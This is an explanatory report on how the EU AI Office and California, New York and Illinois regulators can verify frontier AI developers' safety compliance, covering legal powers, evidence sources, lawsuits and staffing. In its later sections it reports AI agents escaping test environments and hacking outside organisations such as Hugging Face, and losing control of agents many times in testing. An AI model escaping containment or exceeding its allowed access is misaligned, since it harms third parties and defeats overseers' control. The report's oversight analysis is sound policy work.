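# Can regulators verify that frontier AI developers meet legal safety minimums?

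## What a legal safety floor requires and what it means to verify one

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks for their users. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. These companies have had legal safety duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois begin to take effect in January 2027. The duties in each place form a legal safety floor, the least that the law requires of every covered developer, whether that is a safeguard, a test, a published plan or a report. Most of the facts that determine whether a company has met the floor are on its own computers, so a regulator has to get evidence from the company or find it elsewhere.

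### Why governments set a common minimum

By 2025 the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, documents that explain how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings that open SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. It legislated anyway because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York's legislature later repeated the finding almost word for word. Competition is another reason to bind every company. A company that spends weeks on testing falls behind a rival that skips the tests, so a voluntary standard is least effective for the companies that most need one.

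California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach that would build on the industry's expertise, make companies publish more, and set up independent ways to check their safety claims. SB 53 followed within months. A California State Assembly analysis called it a "light-touch" bill, narrower than SB 1047.

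### The four laws

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. All providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* connects this risk with "high-impact capabilities" and with harm to health, security or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, according to the compliance guide *GPAI models*. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by deliberately trying to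 make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. *Article 55* requires those that don't follow the code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, models already on the market by then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

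SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten topics, including the capability thresholds that signal catastrophic risk, the security of model weights (a model's learned numbers) and the company's internal use of its own models. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish a transparency report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send summaries of any internal-use assessments to the California Governor's Office of Emergency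 Services (Cal OES), normally every three months. The statute also requires reports of critical safety incidents, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its thresholds and framework topics match California's, with a small change in wording. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not develop,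 deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement, naming its owners and contacts, on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may add reporting requirements by regulation.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows the California and New York laws, including the thresholds and New York's 72-hour deadline. Large developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027. The framework duty starts a year later, as does a requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York imposes.

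According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, even if the developer has no office there. The firm counts only a handful of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

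### Verification, disclosure, monitoring and enforcement

Verification means checking a developer's statement against evidence that the developer does not control. Suppose a company states that it tested whether a new model would help with biological weapons before releasing it. Publishing that statement is disclosure. If officials read each such report as it comes in, compare it with the last one and ask the company about the differences, they are monitoring. Much of the AI Office's work so far has been monitoring, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its preferred initial tool. To verify the company's statement, officials need evidence the company cannot edit, such as the result of a repeat test by an outside laboratory. Enforcement comes after a finding, when an attorney general sues or the Commission imposes a fine.

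Commentators disagree about how much verification California's SB 53 contains. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but adds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The critics have the better case on the wording of the statute. The law mostly produces statements that somebody could verify. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but no clause obliges anyone to compare a company's framework with what the company does.

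Illinois goes further. Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), reads the audit duty as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. A smaller provision of the same law uses "verification" more loosely. It requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make reports easier to compare across companies, but it won't independently confirm what developers claim.

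### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a developer has two models. Model A is about to go on sale. The company tests whether A can help someone make a biological weapon, finds that it cannot, and publishes an accurate account of the test. Model B is more capable. Engineers use it inside the company, nobody has tested it, and the published account does not mention it.

Every sentence in that account is true, so it passes a check for correctness, but it fails a check for completeness because it leaves out B. The two checks require different evidence. An inspector can check the claim about A by requesting the test log, the date of the test, and the names of the people who ran it. The account contains no claim about B for her to check, so to discover B she needs a list of the company's models from another source, or at least a figure for its total computing use that is too large for A alone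 to explain.

It is unclear whether the omission is also illegal. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party. The company never made B available outside the company. It must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but it has nothing to summarise if nobody assessed B. The company would still be in breach if its framework promised to assess models like B, or if the published account misled readers by implying that it covered everything.

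In the EU, the answer depends on what the engineers do with B. The law does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before market release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. But a provider that builds a systemic-risk model into its own system and puts that system into service cannot rely on the exception for purely internal processes, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). So before a regulator can call the report legally incomplete, it has to learn that B exists, how much computing went into it and what the staff use it for.

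Regulators rely on developers even to determine who is covered, because the state thresholds are based on a count of computing operations that developers do themselves. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology is to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" when it reviews them each year.

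### What it takes to check each duty

Anyone can use public documents to check whether a developer has met some of its duties, such as publishing a framework, releasing a transparency report with a new model, and publishing a justification within 30 days of changing the framework. New York's office will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see if a developer is missing. But developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, in which case a reader can confirm that a document exists but can't see all of it.

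Regulators need records to verify that a test took place before release. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that EU providers must keep technical documentation on a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. In all three states, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. Regulators also need records to enforce reporting deadlines, because they can't apply a limit of 15 days from discovery without the internal messages that show when the discovery happened. Since the developer makes these records, they count as independent evidence only when an inspector can match them with something held elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's invoices or a contractor's copy of the results.

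The hardest duties to check are those that require a safeguard to work, such as the EU duty to mitigate systemic risks. A developer may promise a filter in its framework to stop the model from giving weapons advice, and a log can show that engineers installed it. But someone has to try to get past the filter to learn whether it stops a determined user, and someone has to talk to the staff to learn whether the head of safety can really halt a launch. One topic can need every kind of check. For the protection of model weights, the published framework shows that a company has a policy and access logs show whether staff followed it, but only an attempted break-in shows whether the policy keeps intruders out.

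### The company as part-author of the standard

Most of the specific requirements in the state laws concern documents. The laws address safety measures mainly through the framework, and they set the topics it must cover but let the company decide its content. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so the company writes part of the standard by which the state will judge it.

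Suppose one developer's framework says "An outside team tests every model for four weeks before release" and another's says "We involve outside experts where appropriate." Both address the required topic of third-party assessment. An inspector with the right records could quickly catch a breach of the first promise, but it is hard to imagine what would breach the second. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) classes the California and New York provisions on this topic as "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. It can also rewrite a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification.

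There is a decent case for letting companies set their own standards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on published frameworks, with similar bills in other states. But the regulator has to learn a different standard for each company, and a finding of full compliance means little if the company's promises were weak. New York discourages vague promises by requiring detail, but does not settle how much detail is enough. The EU sets more of the standard in law, since the act itself contains the duties to evaluate and mitigate risks, but those duties are broad and somebody still has to decide what counts as adequate.

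### The mistaken, the careless and the deceptive

Developers fall below the floor for different reasons, and the reason affects what a regulator will find when it looks.

A mistaken developer believes that it complies. For example, it might count the computing used in a model's original training run but forget that later fine-tuning counts too, and so conclude that the model falls under the threshold. The AI Office's dialogues suit this kind of developer well because it keeps honest records, so a regulator that asks the right question will get a true answer that exposes the error.

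A careless developer knows the duty but does not do the work. For example, a team skips a promised test to make a launch date, and someone copies last year's paragraph into the new report. The report looks normal, but an inspector who asks for the test results will find that they are missing from the records.

A deceptive developer knows that it is below the floor and hides it. It can invent the missing results, keep model B off every list it hands over, or coach its staff before an interview. Its files may look better than an honest competitor's, so asking for more files will not help much. The regulator needs evidence produced without the company's involvement.

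The difference also matters legally, because SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. New York and Illinois have the same exemption. An attorney general who finds a false statement may therefore have to work out whether the exemption applies. There is no such exemption for a developer that breaks its own framework.

### Where evidence can come from

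Regulators can inspect developers directly by having their own staff, or experts they appoint, examine the model, the records or the premises. They can also use safety reports that developers publish or file, incident reports, and information from employees who come forward and from outside auditors and evaluators. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California a package of public reporting, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation also includes the press as a source of information.

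## What regulators may demand, inspect and punish

The European Commission has wider powers than any other body that enforces legal safety minimums. It can demand documents, have experts test a model, order a company to change or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Officials in California and New York can obtain documents and sue, but those states' frontier AI laws don't give anyone a right to examine a model. The Commission's powers are a few months old, so most evidence on how they work still comes from the legal texts.

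### Demanding documents and answers

The European Commission's basic tool is the request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it ask a provider for the documentation the Act already requires the provider to keep, and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and state the fines for a misleading answer. A company may reply through its lawyers, but it remains responsible for what they send.

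This power partly solves the problem of completeness. Take the developer that published an accurate account of model A but left out model B, which its engineers used in-house. The Commission could ask it to list every model it has trained above a given size and to explain what its staff do with each one. If the company left B off the list, the Commission could try to fine it for answering a formal request incompletely, even if leaving B out of the published account was lawful. But the company still writes the answer, and an official who doesn't know about B has little reason to doubt it.

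The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or a change. The Act gives little detail about the form of this dialogue. The fine for misleading information appears in the same clause as the formal request, so a company could argue that the fine doesn't cover an evasive answer in a meeting.

### Testing the model itself

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents and answers it has gathered are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Office must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, but it doesn't have to wait for an accident or show that the provider has broken the law.

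The Act mentions access to source code and access through APIs, the interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, access may also cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may include every level of access that the provider's employees have.

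These levels of access can reveal very different things. Suppose a provider states that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon. An examiner with API access can send the model requests and see whether it refuses. An examiner with the weights can retrain a copy to stop refusing and then test how much weapons information it can provide, as someone who stole the weights would. An examiner with employee-level access can test versions that the developer may run in-house without the public product's safeguards.

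The regulation also addresses some of the ways a provider could spoil a test. The provider must not leave in place technical limits that "materially impede" the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds for the connection. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do. This matters because a company that could read the examiners' questions could train the model to answer them well, and the next evaluation would then measure the effect of that training.

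The Commission can choose outside experts for this work through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from its scientific panel. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert's appointment. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few people are both independent and qualified to assess frontier models. Many qualified people have probably learned the work on contracts with developers. The regulation only requires the Commission to consider such contracts, so the Commission could still appoint someone who has had one.

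Article 92 gives access to models, but Articles 91 to 93 don't mention entering a company's offices or questioning its staff. The Commission can do both under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. To learn what a test can't show, such as whether the head of safety can halt a launch, the AI Office depends on written answers, internal records that the company agrees to produce, and people who come forward.

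### The scientific panel

The Act also lets outside experts prompt an investigation. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the support of at least a simple majority of members, or 31 of the 60. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

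An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, since under Article 90 it only "may" use its powers. The panel also can't compel a company to give it evidence, so its members are most likely to issue an alert about a released model that they can study themselves, and much less likely to learn about model B.

### Orders, commitments and withdrawal

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine.

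The clause on complying with duties covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign companies, but not Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The separate clause on reducing systemic risks applies only when an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". So the Commission has to evaluate a model before it can use that clause to seek a stronger safeguard against, for example, weapons advice. The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model has no such condition, although a court would presumably expect strong evidence for so severe a step.

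A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end a case by offering to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the rules. A settlement may improve safety sooner than a long dispute would, but it can leave the facts unsettled, and the AI Office then has to verify that the provider keeps its commitments. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen the case if the commitments fail or if it closed the case because of misleading information.

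The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Of the powers in these laws, this one is best suited to stopping a dangerous release, but the Commission can use it to do so only if it learns of the danger in time.

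### Fines

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke its duties under the Act, failed to carry out an Article 93 measure, refused access to a model, ignored a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to one.

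Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access. Article 101 contains no lower tier, so a false answer carries the same maximum fine as the breach it hides. Christoph's figures match those in Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. The difference could affect the advice a company's lawyers give, because under the lower cap a company that had broken a safety duty could face a much smaller maximum fine for hiding the breach than for admitting it.

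Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the evidence under strict conditions. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

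The Commission has a generous five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. This helps in cases of concealment, because the decisive document may turn up years after the model's release.

### What the states can do

California splits oversight under SB 53 between Cal OES and the Attorney General. Cal OES receives developers' reports and risk summaries, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the test results behind a summary, examine a model or fine anyone. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, by suing a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to inspect either.

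General state law fills part of this gap. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department, including the Attorney General, subpoena records and witnesses during an investigation and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Investigators could use this power to get the full versions of redacted documents, since SB 53 doesn't specify who may read them. A subpoena can also make an employee answer questions under oath, which Articles 91 to 93 don't provide for. Subpoenas are poorly suited to testing a model, because an investigator can demand the record of a test but needs the company's cooperation or a court's help to run a new one on the company's computers.

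New York's new AI office is part of a department that also supervises banks, whose examiners can routinely inspect a bank's books. The RAISE Act does not appear to give the AI office a comparable right, so it can mostly examine only the disclosure statements, incident reports and risk summaries that developers file. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, which could prove useful. For example, it might require each large developer to report every model it uses internally and the computing that went into it, which would force the owner of model B to disclose it or lie. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and has a general power to subpoena businesses over repeated fraud or illegality.

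From 2028, Illinois will put private auditors inside large developers. The developers will hire these auditors, who will be the state's closest equivalent to inspectors.

| Body | What it can demand | What it can inspect | What it can order or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, including the AI Office | Documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | Models, including weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
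| California Attorney General | Records and testimony, by subpoena under general state law | No inspection power in SB 53 | Lawsuits for up to $1 million per SB 53 violation, and other remedies under general law |
| Cal OES | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No inspection power in SB 53 | No power to fine under SB 53 |
| New York's AI office and Attorney General | Required filings, plus any reports the office adds by regulation; records by subpoena from the Attorney General | No express power to examine models | Lawsuits by the Attorney General for up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

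### The first requests in the EU

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expected providers to have already worked out whether the rules covered their models, prepared their documents, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

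In May, Christoph said the office could begin either by sending routine requests to every company that had signed the code or by waiting for something to go wrong. The August requests look much more like the first. Routine questions are unlikely to expose a determined liar, but the office can compare the answers across companies and with what each company says later.

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face in OpenAI's case. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed the requests in Dublin on 14 October without naming the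 companies. She said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A few days earlier, she had told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

A thin or selective voluntary disclosure may annoy the AI Office, but once the Office makes a formal request under Article 91, the company can be fined for an incomplete reply.

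On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So by its own account, the Commission had not yet used its power to test the models in these two cases.

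The implementing regulation allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings is a step towards a possible fine, but earlier experience suggests that the fine itself could take a while. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act began to apply to them, and that none of the early cases led to a fine within the first year.

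### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8), quoted in a study of internal deployment by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption extends well beyond universities, since it also covers "product-oriented" research, according to a recital in the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

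On that wording, the companies have a straightforward defence, because the agents escaped during tests and California's Attorney General describes the OpenAI models involved as experimental versions. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted the Commission's reach in October for this reason. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, had found similar doubts in September, after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also got into real companies' systems during a test. The companies also have a practical argument, because developers start many training runs and abandon a lot of them. If the full set of duties applied to each run, developers would have to write risk assessments for models that nobody will ever use.

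The people who spoke to Bloomberg gave the Commission's side, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument works only if the duty to assess risk applied to these models at that time, and commentators have suggested a few reasons why it might have.

A company can put a model into service without selling it. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company, so it would end when engineers start using the model for their ordinary work. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Guidance from the European Commission also suggests this for models with systemic risk. But Apollo Research accepts that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models.

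Another argument relies on the next part of Article 2(8), which takes "testing in real world conditions" out of the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether it meets the Act's requirements. An agent that accidentally escapes from a laboratory and attacks a working website is operating in the real world, but its escape doesn't fit that definition well.

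In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report similar incidents in future.

The argument from internal use seems the strongest of these, and it depends on how OpenAI used each model. If the company's engineers already relied on a model for everyday programming when its agents escaped, OpenAI would struggle to call the model a mere experiment. If the model had only run in tests, the exemption probably covers it. OpenAI holds the evidence, so the Commission may have to send a request for information to find out whether the Act applies. The company could then object that the Commission may ask only for what it needs to assess compliance, and that there is no compliance to assess if the model falls outside the Act. OpenAI might also argue about timing, because its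 agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

The outcome will determine how early the AI Office can examine a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is true only if the Act applies before release. If the companies' reading prevails, the office will usually have to wait until a model is on sale or in service before testing it. The office could then still ask how the company had tested the model beforehand, but it would be too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory.

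### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has avoided this dispute by relying on general laws that have no exemption for AI research. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, then served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

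The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. SB 53 is not in the caption, but it could still play a part in the case because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another statute.

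Bonta probably chose the laws in the caption largely for their remedies. SB 53 offers the state a civil penalty, while those laws also allow a judge to order a company to change its conduct. Bonta seeks both penalties and such orders. If he wins, the court could tell OpenAI how to secure its test environments, which would resemble an Article 93 measure more closely than anything SB 53 provides.

Some of the allegations would also suit an SB 53 case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To win under SB 53, though, the state would have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or that the policies were part of the company's published framework.

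The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the investigation's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet tested these claims. If they are accurate, the state got a figure from the company without the records it would need to check it or to tell which incidents were serious.

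The lawsuit gives the state another way to get those records. In a civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. The case could easily take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models at issue.

Other US authorities have also become involved, through a multistate letter and a reported Federal Trade Commission inquiry. The FTC has general powers to demand documents and act against deceptive business practices, so it wouldn't need a frontier AI law to bring a case.

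### Inspection before harm and investigation after it

Bonta's lawsuit and the reported EU investigations both followed break-ins at other organisations. Investigators have an advantage after a break-in because the victim has its own evidence. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Hugging Face's records are outside OpenAI's control, so an investigator can use them to check OpenAI's account of when the attack began and what the agents did.

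Before anything has gone wrong, inspectors have no victims to interview, and the only evidence of a hole in a test environment may be in the company's own systems, where the company itself may not have noticed it. Inspectors therefore have to produce independent evidence, for example by trying to break out of the environment or by running tests the developer hasn't seen. Article 92 allows this, at least for models the Act covers.

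A subpoena is legal at this stage but less useful. US courts have long let agencies demand records just to check that a company is obeying the law, so Bonta would not have needed to wait for an attack. But he would have had to know what to ask for, and he would have received records that the company made. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself ignored or missed the signs in July that its agents had escaped. With a subpoena a week before the attack, the Attorney General's office might have found those signs in the logs, if someone there could have recognised them.

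## Staff, budget and technical expertise at the enforcing bodies

How well a regulator can use its powers depends on how many staff it has, how technically skilled they are, and what tools and computing power they have for running tests. An inspector who has never worked with frontier AI systems can miss signs of a failed safeguard even with access to all of a company's logs. The European AI Office has skilled staff, but not many. California's governor has proposed ten posts to implement SB 53, mostly for legal and administrative work. The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than either, but it doesn't enforce any law.

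### How many people supervise frontier models in Brussels

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups. The largest covers the whole office, which also funds research and promotes the use of AI. A few months before the August 2026 powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That unit identifies the systemic risks of the most capable models and works out how to test for them. A separate regulation and compliance unit contributes to investigations and handles sanctions (EUbusiness). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units combined.

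The lowest figure, 36, comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and describes the unit that evaluates models, almost certainly the AI safety unit. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times report that put the unit at about 40 people. Virkkunen may have included seconded experts whom Stan left out, or a few people may have left by July. Either way, roughly 40 people assess frontier models, and another 30 to 35 handle rules and cases.

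The announced addition of 38 posts is harder to interpret. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The same number appears in a financial statement that the Council of the EU published with the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. In that statement, the Commission estimated that it needed 53 full-time posts for new tasks and could fill 15 by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to recruit.

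If these are the same 38 posts, which seems likely, the Commission wanted them for supervising AI systems (finished products, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model) and AI inside very large online platforms, not for evaluating frontier models. The office has since taken on that work. The amended law lets it carry out on-site inspections for these tasks, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The office may therefore have gained the 38 staff and the extra work at the same time. The Commission wrote in the financial statement that existing staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision".

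Politis also reports that the Commission expects about 40 more contract posts across the two enforcement units during 2027. These could be the same 38 posts, rounded up, in which case the two units will grow from 71 people to about 111. If they are separate and everyone joins those units, the total will be close to 150.

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That figure covers only people who supervise these models, so the fair comparison is with the 71 staff in the two units rather than the office's 140. The 71 are less than half of what Pour Demain wants, and some of them also work on other parts of the Act. The Commission would still be about 50 people short after adding 40.

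The office has also grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Around the end of that year Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by December, which would have made 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" the following year suggests that the office missed that target.

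### Why hiring has been slow

Pay is the most obvious reason the European Commission struggles to hire technical staff. Transformer found that the Commission's recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. That is a good salary in most professions, but technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told the publication that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to offer more. For the new system-supervision posts, the Commission set aside about €4.9 million in 2027 to cover 48 contract staff and seconded national experts, or roughly €101,000 each, which is also far below what the top companies can pay.

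Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce an appointment until the summer of 2026. The newest contract posts may also be slow to fill. Forkast gives 8 September 2026 as the application deadline for about 40 jobs, which may be the posts that the Commission expects to open during 2027.

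Staff must also be EU citizens, and Baneth described an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few European specialists have the right skills, and that many of them move to the United States or to AI centres such as London and Paris. Brussels isn't one of those centres. At least two AI Office employees left for the UK institute in 2025.

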